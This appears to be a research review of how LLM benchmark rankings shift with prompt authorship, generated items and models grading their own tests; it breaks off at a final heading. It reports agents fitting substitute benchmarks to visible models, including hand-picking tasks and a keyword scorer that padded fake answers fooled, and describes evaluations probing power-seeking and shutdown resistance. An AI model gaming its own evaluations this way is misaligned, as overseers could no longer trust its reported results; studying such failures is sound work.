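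*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models on original and paraphrased items. It divides the effect of leakage into a uniform part, which raises scores without changing ranks, and a differential part, which favours some models over others. It reports that rankings rarely changed. A paraphrase keeps the original author's choice of problem, so such comparisons are better evidence about leaked wording than about authorship.

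### Learning a crowdworker's habits

In the late 2010s, researchers usually trained a language model on one part of a benchmark and tested it on another, and the same crowdworkers often wrote both parts. A model could score higher by learning those workers' habits, such as a favourite phrase or a typical way of making a statement false.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined the effect of who wrote the items in datasets that included MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions. Models did better when their input included a label for the worker who wrote each item, and they could identify items by the most productive workers from the text alone. They often did worse on items by workers who had written none of the training data. The paper recommends that different people write the training and test items.

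Today's general models learn from text by many authors, and evaluators usually test them without first training them on the benchmark, so the models have less opportunity to learn one worker's habits. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on a benchmark's published examples or on synthetic problems modelled on them. For example, a model trained on GSM8K's large training set has learned from problems written in the same project as the test problems. Even then, the ranking changes only if some models benefit more than others.

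### Prompts from 75 countries

GSM1k's writers tried to produce the same kind of problem as GSM8K's. Chatbot users have no such aim, so their prompts vary far more. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. The participants included samples meant to represent the UK and the US, and smaller groups from other countries. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

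To rank the models, the researchers treated each pair of answers to the same prompt as a contest and counted close ratings as ties. They imagined a walker moving at random between models, stepping more often towards models that win. Each model's score is the share of time the walker spends there. The analysis used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants who had each held equal numbers of every conversation type.

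Model scores based on the ratings of 100 randomly drawn participants varied so much across 1,000 draws that no clear order emerged among the top ten models. Rankings also varied with participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, LLaMA-7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B was seven places higher in Africa. Results also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

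The regional changes in ranking are among the largest in the data, but each is based on only part of the sample. Since random groups of 100 people produce unstable rankings, some of the movement would have occurred even if region made no difference. A fairer test would compare each regional group with random groups of the same size.

PRISM's ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons, including Arena's greater share of coding prompts and differences between the participants. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which may have favored some models.

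Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they asked about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than those in the US. But most subjects attracted a broad mix of people. The researchers grouped prompts with similar meanings, and 84% of the groups were at least as diverse as a random selection of participants would be. One group contained versions of "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Even on near-identical prompts like these, people preferred different answers, so at least some of the disagreement in PRISM comes from taste.

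A follow-up suggests that a coarse ranking can stay the same when the prompts change. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants to compare four models, and also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. The simulated users discussed different topics from the real ones and often disagreed with them about individual answers, but they produced the same broad order of models. This is a limited test, because four models form only six pairs.

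### Who writes Arena's prompts

Arena's visitors decide what to ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI, which suggests that developers are heavily represented. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry".

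The team sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the model ranking in each with the overall ranking. Spearman's rho was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple queries, 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing, the lowest of any category. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. The overall ranking could mislead a company that mainly needs a model to process data.

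Some of this variation is noise, because a single category contains far fewer votes than the whole dataset. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) addresses this by estimating how each model's strength changes with the prompt and how uncertain its rank is. The paper illustrates the method with five models from an earlier set of about 55,000 Arena votes. The estimated order changed as prompts grew longer, but the estimates also became less certain, and for long prompts the votes no longer clearly ranked several of the models. In the wider analysis, many apparent differences in rank were too small to distinguish from chance.

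Language also affects which models people prefer. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, grouped Arena votes by prompt language. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two randomly chosen language groups would disagree about which was better, giving larger groups more weight. For the five most disputed pairs, the groups would disagree between 42% and 47% of the time. Usually, voters preferred one model on English prompts and the other on prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. For example, Claude Opus 4 in thinking mode was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini did much better in the non-English groups than the overall result would suggest.

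Those five pairs are the extreme cases, so they do not show how often language changes the order of a typical pair, but they can still matter for choosing a model. Khalaf and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was the best choice across all the votes together, while a mixture of four models was best for protecting the worst-served language group.

### Separating authorship from taste

In both PRISM and Arena, the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. If Polish speakers rank the models differently from English speakers, they may be writing different prompts or preferring different answers to the same prompts. The models may also write better in one language than in the other. Rankings by region or language combine all these effects.

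An invented example shows which data are missing. Two groups of users each write prompts and vote on the answers, and the table gives the share of votes that model A wins against model B.

| | Group 1 judges | Group 2 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's prompts | 58% | not collected |
| Group 2's prompts | not collected | 44% |

If group 2 gave model A 57% on group 1's prompts, and group 1 gave it 45% on group 2's prompts, who wrote the prompts would explain nearly all of the difference. If the two figures were reversed, the judges' taste would explain it. Leaderboard votes are consistent with either result.

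Researchers could fill the empty cells by asking each group to judge answers to the other's prompts. They could use PRISM's stored conversations for this, without writing new prompts. Comparing languages is harder because the judges would need to read both. Translating the prompts would remove that need, but it would make the translator a second author.

An easier method is to hold the prompt constant. Repeated prompts, such as the one about "strawberry", show how much verdicts vary when authorship hardly changes, although the models' answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

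When questions have a definite answer, models can be ranked by accuracy instead of preference. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to mathematics prompts on Arena and kept the 2,143 contests on which the checkers agreed. In 23% of them, one answer was right and the other wrong, and visitors who picked a winner chose the right one 74% of the time. When both answers were correct, visitors still preferred one of them 56% of the time. MiniMax-M1 ranked first in mathematics by votes but fourth by accuracy. Both rankings used the same prompts, so that difference comes from how people judged the answers.

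Scores on benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on taste, but if model rankings change on a rewritten test set, the cause could be either the new writers or leakage of the original items. To separate the two, several teams could write items to the same instructions and keep them all private until after testing. GSM1k may already contain suitable data. If its creators recorded who wrote each problem, they could compare model rankings across writers, since none of the problems were public at the time of testing.

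## Generated items compared with human-written ones

A language model can write a replacement for a benchmark in minutes and for a few dollars. This lets researchers test the effect of a new author far more cheaply than by hiring people to write questions, as was done for GSM1k. Generated questions on the same subjects as the originals have usually ranked models in a similar order. But most studies of such questions included models of very different ability, which makes similar rankings easy to get. When AI agents tried to build short substitutes for long software benchmarks, the substitutes ranked models barely better than chance.

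### Rebuilding MMLU from Wikipedia

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write new questions for seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy, virology and international law. The software splits each source document into passages; the sources here were a few Wikipedia pages per subject. It gives a language model each passage with a summary of the whole document, and prompts it for questions, answers and supporting quotations. It then discards questions whose quotations don't closely match the source, and merges near-duplicate questions. Each subject took less than five minutes and cost under $2.

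Eight Llama and Qwen models took both versions. The table gives each model's average over the seven subjects, calculated from the paper's subject scores.

| Model | Original MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
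| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The two orders are identical, so Spearman's rho is 1.00, as the paper reports. Several averages printed in the paper differ from those used here because they do not match its own subject scores. Using the printed averages would put Qwen2.5 7B second on the generated version and lower rho to 0.93.

The perfect match was partly luck. On the generated version, the models in second, third and fourth place are within 0.6 points of each other, and those in fifth and sixth are 0.4 points apart. Each average has a standard error of about one point, so any of these four pairs could easily have finished in the opposite order. Even if all four had, rho would still have been 0.88.

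Rho would have stayed high because most of the eight models are far apart. Of the 28 pairs, 13 include at least one of the two weakest models, and the original scores in each of those 13 differ by more than 10 points. If a new author's items moved each model's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points, two models 10 points apart would trade places about 0.02% of the time, while two models 1 point apart would do so 36% of the time. Adding a few weak models therefore raises the correlation, even if the new items change the order of the top models.

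Agreement was weaker within single subjects. On the original astronomy questions, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B by 91.4% to 71.7%. On the generated ones, both scored 71.8%, though that set was small and each score on it has a standard error of about 5 points.

### More sources and more question writers

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) compares generated and human-written questions about the same passages. It uses 100 passages from each of 12 question-answering datasets, whose material ranges from encyclopedia articles to medical abstracts. A model read each passage, listed topics worth testing and wrote one question per topic. Thirteen models, from small ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, then answered both sets of questions without seeing the passages.

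In the latest version of the paper, model scores on multiple-choice questions pooled from five question-writing models correlated with scores on the human-written questions at a rho of 0.91. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.73, or roughly 10 of the 78 pairs of models changing order. For open-ended questions, rho was 0.61, which corresponds to about 22 pairs changing order under the same assumption.

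Agreement also depended on which model wrote the questions. The table shows rho for five of the 13 writers.

| Question writer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

GPT-4.1 mini, the smallest model used to write questions, reproduced the human ranking least well on multiple choice, with a rho of 0.75. Its questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the questions were so long and detailed that they helped models find the answer. However, stronger question-writing models did not always reproduce the human ranking better.

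Most of the human-written questions in this comparison made sense only beside their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded them and, where necessary, invented wrong answer options. Of the generated questions, Llama 4 Maverick's own gave results closest to those from the reworded set. Shared wording probably explains little of this similarity, because the results barely changed when two other models did the rewording.

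Majurski and Matuszek also used the open model gpt-oss-120b to rebuild six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks. This is a stricter test because the new questions came from different source material and often covered different topics. Rho was 0.83. The researchers checked 120 of the generated items by hand and found a faulty question or answer in nine.

### New wording, same content

Generated benchmarks usually differ from human-written ones in both content and wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the wording. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The answer options and their order stayed the same. The researchers then assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one wording of each question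 at random, and ranked 34 models by their median scores.

Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. But tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. A typical model gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions. These changes mostly averaged out over thousands of questions.

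The 34 models also differed widely in ability, with average accuracy ranging from 24%, about what guessing achieves with four options, to 87%. They form 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 allows about 28 pairs to change order. The four best models on MMLU all scored 80% or 81%, and their order could have reversed completely without bringing tau below 0.9.

Some paraphrases may have changed the content. GPT-4o mini was told to avoid negations and to complete sentence fragments. Avoiding negations is a problem for questions that ask which option is *not* true, and completing fragments could spoil items from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model must choose the right ending for an unfinished passage. Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so part of the fall in scores may come from altered questions. The stable ranking is somewhat more impressive given that some of the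 new items may have been faulty.

### Substitutes for long software tasks

In *EVALBUILDER* (October 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, a harder job than imitating a set of questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

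Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program for scoring the answers. It could see how seven models had scored on the original benchmark, read records of their attempts, and try out draft tasks on them. The researchers held back three other models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Once an agent had submitted its benchmark, they collected fresh answers from all ten models. For each pair of models, they checked whether the new benchmark put the same model ahead as the original.

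The table gives the percentage of pairs in the correct order. A random ordering would get 50% on average.

| Agent | Original benchmark | All pairs | Both models visible | At least one unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 68.9% | 61.9% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench | 62.2% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 48.9% | 38.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 46.7% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
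| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench | 44.4% | 57.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 61.9% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench | 59.5% | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench | 57.1% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 42.9% | 55.0% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 40.5% | 70.0% | 13.6% |

The ten results average 53%. A random ordering of ten models would match or beat the best result, 68.9%, about 8% of the time, so one such score among ten attempts is weak evidence of skill. Each agent ran only once on each benchmark, so the table cannot show which agent is best at this work.

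DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench correctly ordered 14 of the 20 pairs of visible models, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included an unseen model. Each of those 22 pairs includes at least one of the same three unseen models, so ranking one strong model near the bottom could cause many of the errors. The agents had also repeatedly revised their tasks and scoring to get the visible models into the right order, and those revisions might not have worked for other models.

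DeepSeek-V4-Flash's work on SWE-bench shows how this can go wrong. Many of its first tasks were so easy that every visible model got full marks. It then picked nine tasks on which the visible models' results happened to match their SWE-bench ranking and, to reach the minimum number of tasks, added 31 on which those models all scored the same. This version ordered 90% of the pairs of visible models correctly on the saved answers. The final version did equally well on saved answers, but ordered only 55% of the pairs correctly when the same models answered again.

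Some of the scoring was also poor. GPT-5.4's scoring program for SWE-bench checked for keywords, traces of code and answers of a suitable length. Zhu and colleagues gave it fake answers made up of a task's keywords, a function that did nothing, and padding, and these got high scores.

These failures don't show that generated items rank models differently from human-written items of the same kind. The questions in YourBench cover the same subjects as MMLU in the same format, whereas Zhu and colleagues' agents had to predict success on long projects from about 50 tasks that a model answers in a single response. People might do no better, and the study included no human-built substitutes for comparison. The ten models were also harder to separate than those in YourBench. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers left out three of the 45 pairs because their scores were equal. Three of the agents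 were themselves among the ten models, so self-bias is possible.

### Easier or harder than the originals

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading-comprehension datasets. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about the original passages. The researchers revised their instructions several times because the guidelines for crowdworkers made poor prompts. In the final samples, one researcher judged 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions valid.

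Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared generated questions with human-written ones. For CondaQA, they judged that the generated question followed the guidelines better in 35.5% of comparisons and the human-written one in 32.3%. For DROP, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. The rest were ties. But the generated questions were easier for models. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score that gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one.

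| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

The five models ranked in the same order on the generated and human-written versions of DROP, though they scored about 21 points higher on average on the generated version. On CondaQA, scores were only about 7 points higher on the generated version, but GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and tau between the two rankings was -0.2. Chance could account for much of this reordering, because the generated CondaQA test had just 59 questions. Each score therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, and the five scores span only 8 points. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated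 datasets can't yet reliably replace human-written ones for comparing models, but five models and 59 CondaQA questions are weak evidence for that.

The large rise on DROP may also be due more to the human-written sample than to the generated questions. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other questions from DROP's test set, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues ruled out a scoring bug, and a larger share of numerical answers does not explain the gap either. They found no similar problem with the CondaQA sample.

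Shashidhar and colleagues found the opposite. Averaged over all eight models and seven subjects, scores fell from 73% on the original MMLU questions to 65% on the generated ones. All of that fall came from social science, where the average dropped from 83% to 48%, and world religions, where it dropped from 81% to 53%. The average over the other five subjects rose by about a point, and virology, nutrition and anatomy became easier.

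In social science, the best model got only 52% of the generated questions right, and the top seven models were within 6 points of each other, compared with 12 points on the original questions. Very obscure questions could produce scores this low and this close together, but so could ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. People who checked about 2,000 questions that the same method had generated from other documents judged about 85% of them valid.

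The two studies also gave models different tasks. In Gill and colleagues' tests, the model reads the passage that the question is about, so it sees the same information as the question writer. In YourBench, the question writer works from a Wikipedia page, but the model being tested has to answer from memory, so a question can be hard just because it asks about a minor detail.

The human-written originals differed as well. DROP's crowdworkers had to write questions that an existing model could not answer, which selected for hard ones, whereas MMLU had been public for years and may have leaked into training data. Gill and colleagues kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which probably removed some of the harder ones. Whether generated items are easier or harder therefore depends on the source material, the checks and the benchmark they imitate,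 as well as on the writer.

### How well models judge difficulty

People who generate a benchmark often ask for hard questions. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which questions are hard for students. It used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a large college admission test of reading and writing, each already labelled easy, medium or hard. Models predicted the label from the question, its answer options and an explanation of the correct answer.

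The newest models mostly underestimated the difficulty. GPT-5 labelled all the easy questions correctly, but it called 89% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones easy. It labelled no questions hard. GPT-5.4 recognised about 5% of the hard questions, while the older GPT-4.1 recognised 43% with its best settings. A much smaller language model, ConvBERT, beat all of them after training on labelled questions from the same test.

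Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds nearly every question easy cannot tell where students struggle. When they told GPT-5 to answer as a weak student, its agreement with the true labels rose from 0.14 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its ratings were still far from accurate. The experiment tested how well models rate existing questions, not how well they write new ones, but a model that can't recognise a hard question will probably struggle to write one on request.

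A ranking of AI models depends on how difficult the items are for models rather than for students. The other studies suggest that models misjudge this kind of difficulty too. Majurski and Matuszek asked GPT-4.1 mini for difficult questions, but every model got close to full marks on the resulting test. In Zhu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 tasks for its first SWE-bench substitute. Every visible model got full marks on 42 of them, so only the other eight affected the ranking of those models.

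### Safety questions

Safety evaluations often ask what a model would choose to do, so their items have no correct answer in the usual sense. Perez and colleagues (2022) released such a set in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. It covers 16 topics, such as whether a model wants power or would resist being shut down. People wrote about a third of its 24,500 multiple-choice questions, and language models wrote the rest. In each question, one answer counts as a sign of the behaviour being tested. For example, one question asks whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review, and the model can reply that human input is crucial or that it would like to start today.

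The same models answered human-written and model-written questions very differently. Averaged over the 16 topics, the share of answers showing the behaviour differed between the two sets by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest difference was on power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

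Some of this gap may come from errors in the questions. Some model-written items had no question, and others gave away the expected answer with labels such as "CORRECT" or "PICK THIS". The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were reversed. A reversed key turns a rate of 12% into 88%, so an uncorrected key could account for much of the most striking result. The human-written questions had faults too. A language model graded both sets for quality and gave the model-written questions a higher average, 8.1 out of 10 compared with 7.2.

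Newer generated questions came much closer to the human-written ones. An early version of Claude wrote the original generated set. When a stronger model wrote new questions on the topics that people had covered in the human-written set, the differences shrank to 2 or 3 points. Topic appears to matter, because the gap closed this far only after the topics matched.

These figures measure how far each model's answers shifted, not whether the models changed rank, and with only two models there is only one pair to rank on each topic. The different average gaps for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku suggest that model-written questions don't shift every model's answers equally, but many more models would need to answer both sets to show whether the questions change rankings. The shift is a more immediate problem for developers that set a fixed limit. If a developer rejected any model that seeks power in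 more than half of its answers, Claude 3 Haiku would pass on the human-written questions and fail on the model-written ones.

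## Whether models do better on items they wrote

A model may have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote. Self-bias is a model's tendency to rank higher on an evaluation it wrote or graded than on one made by others. Measured self-bias ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. It tends to be largest when the model that writes the items also decides which answers count as right. Pooling items from several models removes most of it.

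### Giving every model every test

Researchers measure self-bias with a crossed design, in which several models each write a test and then take all the tests. Here are invented scores for three models.

| | A's test | B's test | C's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 65% | 56% | 60% |
| Model C | 55% | 40% | 62% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each model's score on its own test. Model B's lowest score is on its own test, but it still has a self-bias. B trails A by 10 points on C's test. The same gap on B's own test would give B a score of 50%, but it scores 56%, which is 6 points higher than expected. By the same reasoning, C should score 50% on its own test. It scores 62%, which puts it above B, although B beats C on both other tests. A comes first on its own test but has no self-bias, because its lead there is as large as its results on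 the other tests predict.

Measuring whether a model does better on its own test requires its scores on other tests, which show how strong it is, and other models' scores on the same test, which show how hard the test is. Some published checks use only one of these. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares each model family's accuracy on its own tests with other families' accuracy on the same tests. The differences were −0.5 points for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini and 2.0 for Claude, which the paper interprets as no family advantage. But a weak family with a real advantage on its own tests could also score about the same as other families on them.

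### Translation tests by three models

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from. Each model wrote 200 texts per language and a reference translation for each text. All three models then translated every text, and the model that wrote a text graded the translations of it from 1 to 6.

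The researchers turned the grades into ranks for each text and defined self-bias as:

bias(i) = θ(i, i) − average of θ(i, j) over the other models j

Here θ(i, j) is model i's average rank on model j's benchmark. Rank 1 is best, so a negative bias means a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on the other models' benchmarks. The values are averages over the four languages.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
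|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked first on the benchmark it wrote. Claude led its own by a wide margin but came last on the other two. The models must often have tied, because three distinct ranks would add up to 6 and the ranks in each column add up to less than 5.

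To separate the effects of writing and grading, Xu and colleagues also used an independent translation metric to score the translations of the generated texts. In another test, the three models graded translations of human-written texts.

| Model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

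GPT ranked about a quarter of a rank higher when it wrote the texts but did not grade the answers. Grading had a larger effect than writing for all three models. Doing both jobs gave a larger bias than writing alone, and the paper concludes from this that the two biases compound. But for Gemini and GPT, grading alone gave a larger bias than doing both. The comparison is inexact because the grading-only test used different texts, but only Claude's results clearly suggest that the biases compound.

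### Why a model's own texts might suit it

Models may avoid writing texts that they can't translate well, but this can't be the main cause of self-bias. When the models no longer had to supply a reference translation, they wrote harder texts. The error score for Gemini's Bemba texts, for example, rose from 2.7 to 8.5. Yet self-bias on Bemba fell only slightly for Gemini, from −0.59 to −0.52, and it grew from −0.20 to −0.25 for GPT and from −0.62 to −0.76 for Claude.

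Xu and colleagues think a more important cause is that models write repetitively in languages they know poorly, and that each model handles its own patterns best. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Gemini's texts broke down into long strings of repeated words 22.3% of the time, GPT's 5.8% of the time and Claude's never. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole string as "various other activities".

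Claude's texts were the most varied, and its bias from writing alone was the smallest, as this explanation predicts. But GPT had a larger writing bias than Gemini, even though GPT produced far fewer broken texts.

To reduce this bias, the researchers kept only the 50 texts from each model that were least similar to its other texts. Compared with choosing 50 at random, this reduced the writing-only bias from −0.207 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.240 to −0.195 for GPT. Claude's went from −0.053 to 0.045, so it no longer favoured itself. When the models also graded, the filter still reduced Gemini's bias but made almost no difference to GPT's or Claude's.

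Changing the direction of translation had a larger effect. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.15 of a rank. Four of the six biases were positive, meaning the model ranked itself less favourably than the other models ranked it.

Xu and colleagues also ran a check with open-ended prompts like those on Chatbot Arena. Each of the three models wrote prompts, and all three answered them. The model that wrote a prompt then graded the answers to it.

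| Prompt language | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Gemini's and Claude's bias toward themselves was much larger in Bemba than in English or Korean. GPT's bias was about −0.2 in all three languages, so lack of skill in a language can't explain it.

### Other models as the yardstick

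The bias formula treats the other models' rankings as the truth. If those models favour themselves, they rank the others too low, and a fair model can look biased. Suppose three models are equally good. A and B always rank themselves first and order the other two at random, while C ranks all three fairly. C gets an average rank of 2 on its own benchmark and 2.5 on the others, so the formula gives it a self-bias of −0.5.

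The models might also share a preference that people don't have, and no comparison among the three could reveal that.

Self-bias matters much less when the benchmark's author isn't one of the models being ranked, so one way around it is to compare two models only on the third model's benchmark. In the translation results, Gemini beats GPT on Claude's benchmark and beats Claude on GPT's, while GPT beats Claude on Gemini's. That gives a consistent order of Gemini, GPT, Claude, although two of the three margins are less than 0.05 of a rank. When the three models used their Bemba benchmarks to rank Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3, they all produced the same order.

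### Wrong answers in the key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used human-written benchmarks as the baseline in *SILENCER*. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote their own versions of MMLU-Pro and of MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models to get a relative score that adjusts for the test's difficulty. Self-bias is a model's relative score on its own test minus its relative score on the human-written one.

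The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 70% on both tests, these values would mean an advantage of about 7 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in language understanding.

Leaked questions raise a model's score on the human-written test used as the baseline, which hides some of that model's self-bias and exaggerates the self-bias of models that hadn't seen the questions. A statistical check found signs of leakage for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro.

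To find the sources of the bias, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. To test the effect of style, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions. To test the effect of subject matter, they had the model write the questions and used OpenAI's o3-mini, in place of human annotators, to reword and answer them. To test the effect of wrong answers in the answer key, they kept the human-written questions and had the model write the key.

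| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key accounts for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the total bias, so they overlap somewhat.

A model gains from its own answer key because it tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, 7 and 8. Model A answers 7 in 60% of attempts, and model B does so in 20%. If A writes the key, A agrees with it 52% of the time and B 44%. If B writes the key, B agrees with it 68% of the time and A 44%. Each model wins on its own key, whichever answer is right. Yuan and colleagues prove a general result that, for two models, comes down to this:

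average agreement with own key − agreement with the other's key = ½ × sum over answers of (pA − pB)²

Here pA and pB are the probabilities that A and B give a particular answer. In the example, the difference is 60% − 44%, or 16 points. It can't be negative, because squares can't be. The result holds for the average of the two models, so a model whose answers vary may still agree more often with a consistent model's key than with its own.

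### Pooling several authors

Yuan and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. The models combined their lists of topics, paraphrased one another's questions, and revised their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. The researchers next pooled items from several models, keeping the total number the same. Finally, they gave more weight to models whose tests agreed better with the pooled result.

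| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single author | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With corrected items | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| With pooled authors | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| With weighted authors | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Pooling items from different authors accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. A model that wrote one-seventh of a test can benefit from its own habits on only one-seventh of the items. With simple pooling, self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.031 with three authors to 0.008 with seven. Quadrupling the number of items left self-bias at about 0.021, as the generalizability formula predicts.

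Scores on the corrected tests also agreed better with scores on the human-written tests, with the average correlation across all settings rising from 0.655 to 0.833. This correlation compares scores, so it doesn't show how many models changed rank.

### Own-family effects in BenchBench

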